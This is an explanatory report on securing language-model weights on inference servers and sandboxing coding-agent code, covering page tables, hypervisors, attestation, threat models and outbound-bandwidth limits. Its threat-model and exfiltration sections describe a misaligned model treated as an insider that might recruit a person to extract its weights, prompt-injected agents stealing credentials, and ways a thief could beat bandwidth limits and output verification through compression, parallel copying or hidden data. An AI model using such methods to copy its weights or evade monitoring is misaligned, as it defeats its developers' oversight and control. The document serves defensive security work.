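# Isolating AI model weights and sandboxing agent-generated code with hardware and hypervisors

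## Model weights, agent code and the hardware that separates programs

A large language model consists mostly of its *weights*, the numbers that training produced. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on their own hardware, without the developer's safeguards and without paying for the training. A company offers the model as a service by loading the weights into graphics processors (GPUs) and running an *inference server*, the software and hardware that read the weights and compute the model's outputs. Many of these services now include coding agents, in which the model writes programs and shell commands and a machine runs them.

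The company must ensure that only the inference server can read the weights. It must also run code that the model writes without letting that code reach files, networks or machines it hasn't been given access to. Engineers use roughly the same tools for both isolation problems, most of which are older than language models: privilege levels in the processor, tables that specify which memory a program can access, encryption, and hypervisors (the software that runs virtual machines).

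For example, a company might own a model with one trillion parameters, whose weights take up 1 TB at one byte per parameter. The company might rent GPUs in another company's data centre, while its coding agent runs code on separate machines.

### From encrypted storage to the GPU

*Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025) describes a design in which the weight files stay encrypted in storage and a separate key service holds the key. A small program, the loader, fetches the encrypted files, proves to the key service what software it is, receives the key and decrypts the weights inside a protected area. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* for confidential virtual machines follows the same order. Most inference today runs without such protection, according to *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026), a proposal for scrambling the layout of weights in GPU memory.

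Either way, the bytes usually pass through the host's CPU memory, cross the PCIe connection, and arrive in *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM) on the GPU package. vLLM, a widely used open-source inference server, first builds the model's empty layers from a configuration file and then copies the weights into them from the stored files. *Breaking the Ice* (2026) found that the copying time grows in direct proportion to the model's size.

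Loading a model can also leave a second copy of its files in host memory. Linux keeps recently read file contents in spare memory, called the page cache, in case a program reads them again. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) measured the effect with a 16 GB model. When the files were already cached, the engine started in about 11 seconds whether they were stored on a network drive or a local one, because it read them from host memory at roughly 10 GB per second. With the cache emptied and the reads done one after another, the local drive delivered 130 MB per second and the network drive 34.7 MB per second. At those rates, 1 TB takes under two minutes to load from the cache, about two hours from the local drive and eight hours from the network drive. Production systems can load much faster from drives by reading from many in parallel, but operators clearly still have a reason to keep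 the files cached, which keeps the second copy in memory.

The copy in the page cache contains only ciphertext if the loader decrypts the files in its own memory, but it contains readable weights if an encrypted disk does the decrypting.

The example model fits in one current server. NVIDIA's DGX B300 has eight GPUs with 2.1 TB of memory in total, so each GPU would hold about 125 GB of weights. Its standard 2 TB of host memory is enough for the page cache to hold the whole model too. GPUs in NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin generation have 288 GB each, so four would be enough to hold the weights.

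Once loaded into HBM, the weights stay there. A model generates text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and for each token the GPU multiplies the numbers that represent the text so far by the weights, layer after layer. The memory on the chip is far too small to hold the model, so the GPU has to read the weights from HBM again for every token. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, show that these reads limit the speed of generation more than arithmetic does. According to *Who Needs DRAM?* (2026), a model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each moves 140 GB of weights per token and less than 1.4 GB of everything else. The DGX B300 has a combined memory bandwidth of 62 TB per second, according to NVIDIA, so one full read of the example model takes at least 16 milliseconds. That limits a single conversation to about 60 tokens per second.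 Servers therefore process many users' requests together, so that one read of the weights serves all of them.

Mixture-of-experts models read fewer of their weights for each token because they send it through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. *Kimi K3*, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, uses 104 billion of them for any one token. But the next token may need different parameters, so all the experts have to remain in memory, as Patel and Singh note, and the whole model can still be stolen from there.

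Unlike training, inference reads the weights without changing them. Even a small update to a running model requires reloading the whole model, according to *InstantInfer* (2026), a paper on faster start-up. Any write to the weights' memory after loading is therefore a fault or an attack, and a strict rule against such writes does not impair the service. The rule cannot cover all of HBM, because HBM also holds the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for the text so far and grows with every token. Patel and Singh calculate that the cache takes 42.9 GB for one conversation of 128,000 tokens with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

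The system can't forbid all reading of the weights, because the arithmetic needs their actual values. Methods for computing on encrypted numbers exist, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judge them too immature for inference at this scale. So 1 TB of readable weights stays in memory for as long as the service runs.

### One turn of a coding agent

A model's output is text. In *From model to agent*, an account of OpenAI's hosted agents, Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam (2026) explain that a model that "uses a tool" can only propose a call. Another program, which engineers call the *harness*, carries it out.

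*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent handles a user's request for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The harness sends the inference server the request and a list of available tools, including one that runs shell commands. The model's output includes a structured block that names the shell tool and contains the command `cat README.md`, which prints the file. The harness recognises the block, runs the command, appends the printed text to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the inference server. With the file's contents now in its input, the model can produce another command, perhaps an edit. The loop ends when the model produces an ordinary message with no tool call.

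The command runs wherever the harness sends it. Bolin's harness runs on the user's computer. In the hosted version that Xu and colleagues describe, OpenAI's service forwards the command to a container (a restricted environment on a shared kernel) and streams the output back. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reduces the connection to a single function, `execute(name, input) → string`, which takes a tool's name and some input and returns a string. With the example model, the GPU server emits characters, the harness reads them on a second machine, and the command runs on a third. The command cannot reach the weights because they are on a different computer.

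Engineers create this separation through how they arrange the service, and they can get it wrong. In an early version of its system, Anthropic ran the harness and the generated code in one container, together with access credentials. An attacker who planted instructions in a document (a *prompt injection*) only had to get the model to read its own environment to obtain the credentials. Anthropic then moved them out of the generated code's reach. A sandbox may also cover only some tools. The one Bolin describes applies to the agent's own shell tool, while tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits.

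The vLLM server parses a model's tool calls into structured values, and a bug in one of its parsers could execute part of the model's text as code on the machine holding the weights. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2014* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, any authenticated user who got the model to emit suitable text could run code on the server. The flaw required a particular configuration, affected two releases, and scored 8.8 out of 10 for severity. GitLab's *CVE-2025-9141* (2025) dates the advisory to August 2025, and version 0.10.1.1 contains the fix. Because the bug could let code run beside the weights without the operator choosing to allow it, an operator cannot treat "the model only produces text" as a guarantee.

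### Privilege levels and virtual addresses

When programs share a machine, the processor keeps them apart. Each core runs at one privilege level at a time, which determines the instructions and settings available. Arm processors have four levels, and *AArch64 Exception Handling* (2016) lists what typically runs at each: ordinary applications at EL0, the operating system's kernel at EL1, a hypervisor at EL2, and low-level firmware at EL3. Intel and AMD processors number theirs differently, with applications in "ring 3", the kernel in "ring 0" and a separate mode for the hypervisor. On the rented GPU server, vLLM runs as an application, Linux and the GPU driver run at the kernel level, and the hypervisor belongs to the cloud company. Software can normally read the memory of anything running at a less privileged level, which is why renting hardware raises a security question.

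Memory separation depends on a layer of indirection. Programs use *virtual addresses*, which *page tables* map to the physical addresses on the memory bus, according to *Page Tables* in the Linux kernel documentation. The idea dates from the Ferranti Atlas computer of 1962. Hardware called the *memory management unit* (MMU) translates the addresses. On an x86 processor with ordinary 4,096-byte pages, it takes the last 12 bits of the address as a position within the page. It uses the rest, nine bits at a time, to walk down as many as five levels of tables. The last entry gives the physical page and includes bits that specify what the program may do there. Five lookups for every memory access would be very slow, so the MMU keeps recent translations in a small cache called the *translation lookaside buffer*.

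Each program has its own page tables, so two programs can use the same virtual address and reach different memory. More importantly, if a program's tables contain no entry for a physical page, the program has no virtual address that leads to it. GPUs have their own MMUs and page tables, which the driver in the host's kernel sets up.

This isolation would fail if programs could edit their own page tables. On x86, a register called CR3 points to the tables in use, and *x86 paging* explains that code in ring 3 cannot change it. The tables are also outside the memory that the program can address. A program that needs more memory has to make a *privileged call*, a request from less trusted code to more trusted code. For example, when vLLM needs memory for a file, it makes a system call, and the kernel checks the request, picks physical pages, writes the table entries and returns an address. A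 kernel inside a virtual machine can make similar requests, called hypercalls, to its hypervisor.

Virtual machines add a second set of tables, which the hypervisor controls. These tables translate the addresses that the guest's kernel treats as physical. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025), a proposal for a hypervisor that could contain a dangerous AI model, describes how conventional processors use these tables to decide which parts of memory each guest can reach. An attacker who takes over the guest's kernel can rewrite the first set of tables but can still reach only the memory that the second set allows.

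### Devices and the IOMMU

Network cards, storage drives and GPUs can read and write host memory without the CPU copying the bytes. These transfers bypass the CPU's MMU, so the page tables that confine a program don't restrict memory access by a network card the program controls.

The *IOMMU* (input-output memory management unit) sits between devices and host memory and limits which memory each device can reach. It translates the addresses that devices use, according to tables that the kernel or hypervisor maintains. When a cloud company assigns a GPU to a tenant's virtual machine, the tenant's driver can instruct that GPU to copy from any address. But the IOMMU's table for that GPU covers only the tenant's own memory, so an attempt to copy from another tenant's memory fails.

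The IOMMU protects host memory, but a running model's weights are in the GPU's high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The IOMMU does not check a GPU's reads of its own HBM, and traffic over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs, does not pass through it. Jain and colleagues list an unrelated user's GPU on the same NVLink fabric as one position from which an attacker might reach weights.

Mickens and colleagues would give the contained model no direct access to devices. Code on one of the model's processor cores writes a request into shared memory and interrupts a separate core that runs only the hypervisor. The hypervisor examines the request and, if it is reasonable, operates the device itself. This is also a privileged call, with the hypervisor acting as a broker, so every exchange with a device, including the GPU, has to wait for it.

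### The trusted computing base and attestation

Each of these protections depends on other components working correctly. The MMU, for example, protects memory only if the kernel writes its tables correctly. Security engineers call everything that must work correctly for a protection to hold the *trusted computing base*. Cohere's *Security Model* for its encrypted model hosting defines the term in nearly the same way and aims to keep the trusted computing base small, since a few thousand lines of code are easier to check than a few million.

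Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes a design, still early work at the time, in which most of the inference server is untrusted and can change often. Only a small loader, in its own virtual machine, handles decrypted data, and it accepts only programs signed by Anthropic's build system. The trusted computing base is larger than the loader. Anthropic says it would still rely on its cloud providers for the hypervisor and the physical security of the building.

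The key server must also verify that it is communicating with the real loader. It does this through *attestation*, a hardware-signed statement of what code a machine has loaded. In Anthropic's design, a security chip called the trusted platform module (TPM) measures each stage of the boot process and reports a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any of the software changes. The key server releases the decryption key only if the hash matches the expected value. To stop the host from stealing the decryption key in transit, Pattern Labs and Anthropic also include a one-time public key in the signed statement. The key server encrypts its reply with this public key, so the host cannot read the message it relays.

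Attestation establishes which software is running, but not whether that software has flaws. A server running the faulty vLLM release would still have passed attestation.

### Keeping others out and keeping code in

Designs differ in whether they trust the hypervisor. To protect weights on rented machines, Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume an attacker who controls everything outside the protected area, potentially including the host's kernel and hypervisor. They want a *trusted execution environment*, an area of memory that the host cannot read. Mickens and colleagues assume that the attacker is the AI model inside the boundary, and they include the hypervisor in the trusted computing base.

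Shielding a program from its host and restricting what the program can do therefore require separate protections. Encrypting a virtual machine's memory keeps the cloud company from reading it, but does not stop a program inside from opening a network connection and sending files away. A *sandbox*, which limits what the code inside it can read, change, use or contact, does stop that, but the host can still read everything in it. Attestation helps with both kinds of protection. The key server uses it to check the loader before releasing the weights, and in the Guillotine proposal a control terminal uses it to check that the hardware and hypervisor are genuine before loading the model onto them.

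In the example service, isolation mainly protects the GPU server from outside access and confines code on the agent's machines. The GPU server may also need to confine code, as the vLLM bug shows. If a user can get code running there, that code is already inside the area that encryption protects, and the remaining defence is to limit what can leave. Anthropic mentions capping the outgoing bandwidth of servers that hold readable weights as a possible addition to its loader.

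## Deciding who must be kept out, who must be kept in, and where

Engineers choose between these protections by writing a *threat model*, which lists what is worth protecting, who might attack it, and what each attacker controls before the attack begins. The last item matters most, because a protection fails if the attacker controls something it depends on. A company that hasn't decided whether it trusts its cloud provider, for example, can't know whether page tables are enough or it also needs encrypted memory.

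The list of assets should include every copy of the weights. In the example service, these are the 1 TB of readable weights in GPU memory, the stored files, and possibly a copy in the host's page cache. The key that decrypts the files is also an asset. Some copies may be far from the GPU server. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that researchers sometimes keep weights on their own laptops. On the agent's machines, the assets are the customer's files, any access credentials, and any other computers the generated code could contact.

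### Five adversaries

An outside intruder starts with an ordinary customer account, which can send text and read the replies. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists 38 ways to get from there to the weights, including guessing passwords, exploiting unpatched software and bribing staff. The intruder must first get past the service's public interface, then the privilege levels and page permissions on the GPU server. Someone who steals an employee's login starts with that employee's access. For machine design, this intruder is much the same adversary as a dishonest employee, and RAND notes that measures against one also reduce the risk from the other.

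A co-tenant rents machines from the same cloud provider and legitimately controls a virtual machine, its drivers and perhaps some GPUs. Depending on the provider, co-tenants may share a network, a rack or even a physical host with the example service. Jain and colleagues cite an attack in which a modified driver on an uninvolved machine copied the contents of GPU memory during idle moments on the PCIe connection, without running any code on the victim's host. The hypervisor's second-stage page tables, the IOMMU and the partitions in the NVLink fabric separate co-tenants from the service. The company running the service can remove most of this threat by renting whole servers, although it may still share the network and the fabric with other tenants.

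The operator is the cloud company or one of its technicians, and controls the host's kernel, the hypervisor and the building. Only a trusted execution environment protects the weights from the operator, and it may not stop someone who can attach instruments to the hardware. Jain and colleagues describe an experiment in which a passive device on the PCIe bus recorded enough traffic to reconstruct a neural network exactly.

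Companies can be vague about whether the operator counts as an attacker. Anthropic's safety policy promised strong protection against "corporate espionage teams", among other groups. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, an online critique, argues that these must include teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which supply Anthropic with computing power. However good its defences are, Anthropic could have settled the question with a threat model that specified whether it included the operator as an attacker.

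Agent code that is faulty, or that an attacker has hijacked through prompt injection, already runs inside the sandbox and can use every file, credential and network connection there. A faulty command might delete the wrong directory, while a hijacker will look for the sandbox's weakest point. The same sandbox has to contain both, so it makes sense to design it to withstand the hijacker.

The remaining adversary is a model pursuing a goal outside its task. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) classify this as *misalignment*, in which an AI system knowingly acts against its developer's intent. They distinguish it from mistakes, where the system doesn't foresee the harm, and from misuse, where the user wants the harm. They expect ordinary testing to deal with most mistakes. For misalignment, they borrow from computer security and treat the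 model as an untrusted insider.

Such a model controls more than a hijacker does, because it produces the text of every conversation, not only those that a prompt injection reaches. Software on the GPU server parses some of that text, so the model faces two boundaries, the sandbox around its code and the interface through which its output leaves the server. Its weights are never part of its input, so to get a copy it would need to run code on the GPU server or find an accomplice. Shah and colleagues give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help extract its weights.

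Security planners have begun to include this adversary, mostly in addition to the others. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft for defending AI companies against the most capable states, classes misaligned models as a distinct kind of insider threat. It contains no measures specific to them, on the grounds that defences against them largely overlap with defences against states. The Guillotine proposal, by contrast, assumes from the outset that the model is the attacker.

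For the example service, the adversaries and boundaries line up as follows.

| Asset | Adversary | Boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Readable weights on the GPU server | Outside intruder | Public interface, privilege levels, page permissions, limit on outbound data |
| Readable weights on the GPU server | Co-tenant | Second-stage page tables, IOMMU, NVLink partitions |
| Readable weights on the GPU server | Operator | Trusted execution environment |
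| Readable weights on the GPU server | Misaligned model | Software that parses its output, limit on outbound data |
| Key to the stored weights | Outside intruder or operator | Key server that requires attestation |
| Customer's files on the agent's machine | Faulty or hijacked code, misaligned model | File permissions inside the sandbox |
| Access credentials | Hijacked code, misaligned model | Storage outside the sandbox |
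| Other computers | Faulty or hijacked code, misaligned model | The sandbox's network rules |

### Why agent code should run elsewhere

If the company ran the generated code in a sandbox on the GPU server to save money, a single flaw in the shared kernel could let a hijacker read 1 TB of weights. With separate machines, the same flaw would give the hijacker control of a computer that holds some customer files. To get the weights, the hijacker would also need a flaw in the GPU server, which accepts only text.

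Separation also lets the company remove most software from the GPU server. RAND recommends that any code with access to the weights be minimal and use as little outside code as possible. But a coding agent needs compilers, package managers, often an internet connection, and permission to run programs that nobody has reviewed. To meet both needs, the design by Thiergart and colleagues keeps the weights in *weight enclaves*, isolated networks that run only tested and signed code, and puts experiments that AI models conduct in confined environments outside the enclaves.

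The agent's machines also shouldn't hold keys to the weights or any credential that the key server would accept. Otherwise, an escape from the sandbox could give access to the weights.

For ordinary coding, this requires a second set of machines and a network trip for every tool call. The delay is small, since a round trip inside a data centre normally takes less time than the 16 milliseconds or more that the GPUs need for one token. The burden is much greater for work that requires the weights, such as fine-tuning a model or studying its internal workings. RAND points out that many popular debugging and interpretability tools need full access to the weights and fit none of the restricted interfaces it recommends. An agent doing this research would have to wait for someone to test and sign each new program.

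Thiergart and colleagues suggest a partial way around this, in which the strongest model sends out a high-level plan and less capable models outside the enclave write and run the code. The company would then lose some of the benefit of the strongest model.

Separation does nothing for the customer's files, which are on the agent's machine by design. It also wouldn't have stopped the vLLM parser bug.

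### How long a thief needs to copy 1 TB

An intruder who can read the weights still has to copy them out of the building. For one terabyte, the copying time in seconds is 8 trillion bits divided by the outbound rate in bits per second. The last column of the table below assumes that the thief first compresses the model to 1.15 bits per parameter, or 144 GB.

| Outbound rate | Full 1 TB | Compressed to 144 GB |
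|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours | 19 minutes |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 13 days |
| 10 kbit/s | 25 years | 3.6 years |

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, group thefts by whether they last long enough for anyone to respond. A fast theft ends before people can intervene. One that takes days or weeks gives a security team time to notice and stop it. If a theft takes months or years, newer models may have made the stolen one worthless by the time it finishes. Lowering the transfer rate from 1 Gbit/s to 1 Mbit/s moves the example model out of the fast category, and 10 kbit/s makes the theft nearly pointless, at least if the thief has to take the full terabyte through one connection.

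Compression weakens that assumption. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, show that a thief can accept much heavier compression than a company running a service can, because the thief can repair some of the damage with further training. They reduced a model of 1.5 billion parameters to 1.15 bits each. After retraining, it scored 54.9% on a standard multiple-choice exam, against 56.5% for the original. They describe this as 16-fold compression, starting from 16-bit weights. The example model uses 8 bits per parameter, so the same compression would shrink it about sevenfold.

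A larger model, with 7 billion parameters, did much worse in their tests. Its score fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits per parameter, although it received only a twentieth as much retraining. Brown and colleagues also suggest that a 70-billion-parameter model might shrink to 0.1 bits per parameter. They based that estimate on how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals and did not test whether the model still worked. The sevenfold figure is a reasonable warning for a trillion-parameter model, but not a measurement.

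A thief may not need the whole model either. RAND warns that a quarter of the weights of a mixture-of-experts model might provide dangerous capabilities, and advises planners to assume the thief takes only 4 bits per weight. A quarter of a 4-bit copy of the example model would be 125 GB, an eighth of the original. Because thieves may find other ways to reduce how much they must take, RAND recommends setting limits as if the model were at least ten times smaller than it is. Brown and colleagues assume instead that part of a model is worth far less than the whole. RAND's approach leaves the defender with somewhat less bandwidth, but relying on the other assumption could let a thief take a usable model.

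Parallel copying can reduce the estimate more than either of these. Rinberg and colleagues imagine an attacker who controls 10,000 servers and takes a different ten-thousandth of the weights from each. If each server has its own limit of 10 kbit/s, copying the weights takes 22 hours instead of 25 years. A limit therefore has to apply to the total data leaving all the servers that hold the model.

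### What a limit on outbound bandwidth adds

Most defences try to block one particular route to the weights. A limit on outbound data works even when the company doesn't know how the attacker got in, because every theft over the network has to pass through it. In May 2025 Anthropic announced preliminary limits of this kind around the systems that hold its weights. It expected to lower them eventually to the point where stealing the weights before being detected would be very hard. As part of this work, the company also had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why, which improved its ability to detect attacks.

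The limit slows a theft, but someone still has to detect it before it finishes. Brown and colleagues assume a fixed chance *p* of detection each day, so a theft that takes *T* days goes unnoticed with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. At their figure of 0.1% per day, a thief copying 1 TB at 1 Mbit/s would need 93 days and would succeed about 91% of the time. If the daily chance of detection were 5%, the thief would succeed less than 1% of the time. Compressing the model to 144 GB would raise the thief's chance of success to about half at that detection rate.

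Software limits fail if the attacker takes over the machine that enforces them. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want hardware to enforce the limit at the edge of each enclave. Anyone who needs to move more data, such as a full copy of a model, would have to carry it on encrypted drives. This would make it difficult to train one model across several sites, and the draft leaves that problem open.

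The limit must be high enough for the service to send customers their answers. At about 17 bits per token, a conversation at the example model's maximum of 60 tokens per second needs roughly 1 kbit/s. A limit of 1 Mbit/s would carry about a thousand such conversations, before overhead for addressing and encryption. A limit of 10 kbit/s would carry only about ten, which is far too few for a commercial server.

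Shorter outputs would allow a lower limit. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) asked a model to rewrite its answers concisely and then compressed the result, which reduced the text to about 3% of its original size. They also tested a method in which a small model outside asked a large model ten yes-or-no questions and used the ten bits it got back to correct its own work. On the harder tests, this fixed between 7% and 38% of the problems that only stronger models had solved. But the small model did nearly as well when it answered its own questions, scoring within six points of the ten-bit method on seven of the eight tests and higher on two. Most of the improvement seems to have come from the extra thinking, so the ten-bit method is not yet a substitute for sending real answers.

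Image output makes stealing a model faster. Brown and colleagues estimate that one image a day increases a typical user's traffic about fiftyfold. If a thief controlled 200,000 accounts and hid stolen data in a tenth of what they received, extracting the example model would take about four and a half years through text alone, but about a month through text and images.

A defender can also check whether the replies contain hidden data. In the verification scheme that Rinberg and colleagues tested, a separate machine reruns the model with the same random seed and checks whether honest inference could have produced each token. Small numerical differences between runs still let an attacker hide some data, but on a 30-billion-parameter model this came to less than 0.5% of the information in the output. They calculate that a thief who could otherwise remove a 1 TB model in a day through normal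 traffic would need more than 200 days. The checking machine needs its own copy of the weights, so it must be protected too. The scheme also cannot catch a model that leaks information as part of its normal behaviour, since an honest rerun would produce the same text.

No bandwidth limit protects the decryption key, because a 256-bit key is 32 bytes and would pass through a 10 kbit/s connection in a fraction of a second. If the thief already has the encrypted files, perhaps from a backup, they could then decrypt the weights despite the limit around the GPU server.

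Some of the experts RAND interviewed considered these limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them both ineffective and harmful to legitimate use. The answer seems to depend on how much data the work requires. At 400 KB per hour, RAND's example limit for researchers, copying 1 TB would take 285 years. But RAND also suggests that up to 50 researchers might each receive 1 GB per month. An attacker who controlled all 50 accounts could copy the full terabyte in 20 months, or in two months if it were compressed tenfold.

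### RAND's security levels and where companies stand

RAND's 2024 report also introduced five security levels for model weights, which companies and researchers still use to compare defences. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, managed encryption keys |
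| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Dedicated machines, restricted interfaces to the weights |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Confidential computing, hardware limits on output |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete network isolation, except for weights in production use |

The levels summarise expert judgement, and the experts agreed much less about the top of the scale than the bottom. Some thought SL3 would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. The scale also covers only theft of the weights, so a company could reach SL4 and still run agents that destroy its customers' files.

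The 2026 essay *Closing the AI Security Gap*, on the security of AI companies' internal models, puts the leading developers at roughly SL3, able to resist criminals and ordinary insiders but not a determined state. This may overstate their security in places. The essay describes a reported breach in April 2026 in which unauthorised users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access meant for a contractor. Using a model is a much smaller loss than copying its weights, but developers are supposed to control that kind of access well before they reach SL3.

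The companies' stated security aims have differed. The security standard that Anthropic adopted in May 2025 covered sophisticated non-state attackers, but its policy excluded sophisticated or state-controlled insiders. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a critical review from August 2025, found that only Anthropic said it eventually wanted to protect against states. Google DeepMind planned to go no higher than SL4, and only for AI that could fully automate AI research. The review judged that none of the companies was on course to have such protection by the time it was needed.

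Researchers are still working on parts of SL4. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a group of industry, government and academic experts ranked permissions for AI agents third among the most important tasks for the field, confidential computing fourth, and a tamper-resistant hardware module for weights eighth. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (RAND, 2026) applies RAND's five-level approach to research knowledge, because a competitor can learn some techniques from a short conversation, which limiting a server's bandwidth would not prevent.

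The SL5 draft is intended to give companies the option of reaching that level by 2028 or 2029. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. According to Thiergart and colleagues, current GPUs are not secure enough to meet this threat, partly because their manufacturers exclude physical attacks from their threat models. The draft also forbids any connection between the protected network and the outside world, and it covers only training, research and internal use. The example service answers customers over the internet from rented machines, so it could not meet the draft standard however well the company isolated its weights.

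## Setting page permissions on the memory that holds weights

The processor already checks page permissions on every memory access, so an operator can use them to protect weights with almost no slowdown. On the example service's GPU server, page permissions apply both to the host memory that the weights pass through during loading and to the HBM where they stay. The CPU and the GPU have separate page tables, and the CPU's are easier to follow.

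### One read of a weight in host memory

Suppose the loader runs in a virtual machine on an Arm server and reads one byte of the weights from host memory. The load instruction contains a virtual address. If the translation lookaside buffer has no translation for it, the MMU walks through the guest kernel's page tables to find the address that the kernel treats as physical. Arm's guide series *Learn the architecture* (2019) calls this the *intermediate physical address*. The MMU then looks it up in the hypervisor's second-stage page table to get the real physical address.

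Both tables contain permission bits, and the MMU allows an access only if both permit it. If the guest's entry allows reading and writing but the hypervisor's allows only reading, the loader can only read.

When the guest's table blocks an access, the guest's kernel handles the error, often by ending the program. When the second-stage table blocks it, the processor switches to the hypervisor and reports the intermediate address. Making the weights read-only in the second-stage table therefore also lets the hypervisor detect attempts from inside the guest to change them.

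The second stage makes a full lookup slower. The guest's page tables are at intermediate addresses, so the MMU must translate each table's address before reading it. With four levels in both sets of tables, reading one guest table takes four second-stage reads plus the read itself, so reading four guest tables takes 20. Translating the final address takes another four, for a total of 24 memory reads, compared with four on a machine without a hypervisor.

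In Arm's standard format, two bits in each page table entry control reading and writing. *Modern iOS Security Features* (Steffin and Classen, 2025), a study of how Apple protects its page tables, lists the four settings.

| Bits | Application | Kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | No access | Read and write |
| 01 | Read and write | Read and write |
| 10 | No access | Read |
| 11 | Read | Read |

Two more bits forbid execution, one for applications and one for the kernel. None of the four settings lets an application read a page that its kernel cannot read, so the guest's page tables can protect the weights from other programs but not from the guest's kernel.

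### Write-or-execute and execute-only memory

The loader has to write the weights into memory once. It can then use a system call to remove write permission before the server accepts its first request. Neither the weights nor the key-value cache ever needs execute permission, but the cache has to stay writable. The server's own code needs execute permission but not write permission.

Together, these settings follow a *write-or-execute* policy, under which no page is writable and executable at the same time. An attacker who can write into the server's memory therefore can't add new instructions there and run them. The attacker may still be able to string together pieces of the server's existing code, so the policy makes an attack harder but not impossible.

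Page permissions are harder to set for programs that compile code as they run, because these programs have to write instructions before running them. For this case, Apple's processors have a register that changes what one thread may do with a piece of memory without a system call or a new walk through the page tables. Apple's *Operating system integrity* describes it under the name Fast Permission Restrictions.

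Memory can also be *execute-only*, which means the processor can run the instructions in a page but no program can read them as data. *Making 'syscall' a Privilege not a Right* (Yang, Vahldiek-Oberwagner et al., 2024) uses this to hide a three-byte piece of code that makes system calls. The code sits at a random place in an execute-only region, and the rest of the region is filled with instructions that raise an alarm. An attacker can't read the region to find the code, and guessing will probably trigger the alarm. An inference server could similarly hide its own code from an attacker who wants to reuse it. It can't hide the weights this way, because the processor has to load them as data to multiply by them.

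### What page size does to speed and precision

The example model takes up 244 million pages of 4 KiB (4,096 bytes), or 477,000 pages of 2 MiB. The last column below assumes that the GPUs read the whole model every 16 milliseconds and need a new translation for every page.

| Page size | Pages for 1 TB | Table entries at 8 bytes each | Translations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 KiB | 244 million | 2 GB | 15 billion |
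| 2 MiB | 477,000 | 3.8 MB | 30 million |
| 1 GiB | 932 | 7.5 KB | 58,000 |

Arm's guide to memory management describes page size as a trade-off. Large pages need fewer table reads and make better use of the translation lookaside buffer (TLB), while small pages give finer control. A TLB with 1,500 entries covers about 6 MB of memory with 4 KiB pages and 3 GB with 2 MiB pages. In a virtual machine, the hypervisor has to use large pages too, or the TLB will fill with small pieces of the guest's large pages.

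The trade-off is easy for weights because they all need the same permissions, so precision matters only at the edges. If the last page of weights also held the start of the key-value cache, up to 2 MiB of weights would have to stay writable. The server can avoid this by starting the weights on a page boundary and leaving the end of the last page empty, which wastes less than 2 MiB per GPU. If a program ran past the end of a neighbouring buffer, an unmapped page on each side of the weights would also stop it before it reached them.

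### The GPU's own page tables

*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) explains that an NVIDIA GPU stores separate page tables in its own memory for each process that uses it. Each entry includes a read-only bit, a privilege bit, and two bits that indicate whether the page is in the GPU's memory or the host's.

The GPU supports pages of 4 KB, 64 KB and 2 MB. Programs can't choose between them, but the driver uses 2 MB pages for ordinary allocations. Each 2 MB page has a 16-byte entry, so the entries for the 125 GB of weights on each GPU in the example take up about 1 MB.

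GPU memory is designed to be easy to share. In NVIDIA's programming interface, a program creates a block of physical memory, maps it to a range of virtual addresses, and sets the access rights for each device. According to NVIDIA's *Virtual Memory Management*, a program can also import an existing block and map it again. On suitable hardware, programs can use NVIDIA's "fabric memory" to share memory over NVLink with GPUs in other machines.

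Each of the eight GPUs in the example holds its own part of the weights, and the GPUs mostly exchange intermediate results. The server can therefore give the other GPUs access only to the buffers for those results. AMD's *Virtual memory management* describes two ways to share memory on AMD GPUs. One enables access between two devices for ordinary allocations in general, and the other sets access for each buffer separately. Setting access for each buffer is safer for a server that holds weights, and AMD says that it doesn't slow down allocation.

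### Who may read

Inference has to read the weights, so they can be unreadable only to particular programs, threads, virtual machines, processor cores or devices. Hardware can make most of these distinctions, but someone controls each setting.

| Mechanism | What it can tell apart | Who can change the setting |
|---|---|---|
| Guest's page tables | Programs | The guest's kernel |
| Protection keys | Threads within a program | The program itself |
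| Second-stage page table | Virtual machines | The hypervisor |
| GPU page tables | Programs on a GPU | The GPU driver |
| IOMMU | Devices | The kernel or the hypervisor |

The last column decides which adversaries a mechanism can stop.

*Protection keys* make the finest distinction in the table. The kernel labels each page with a key number, and each thread has a register with two bits for every key. One bit disables all data access to pages with that key, and the other disables only writing. Linux kernel documentation lists 16 keys for x86 processors and eight for Arm. The keys don't restrict instruction fetches, so Yang and colleagues could make their region execute-only by disabling data access to it.

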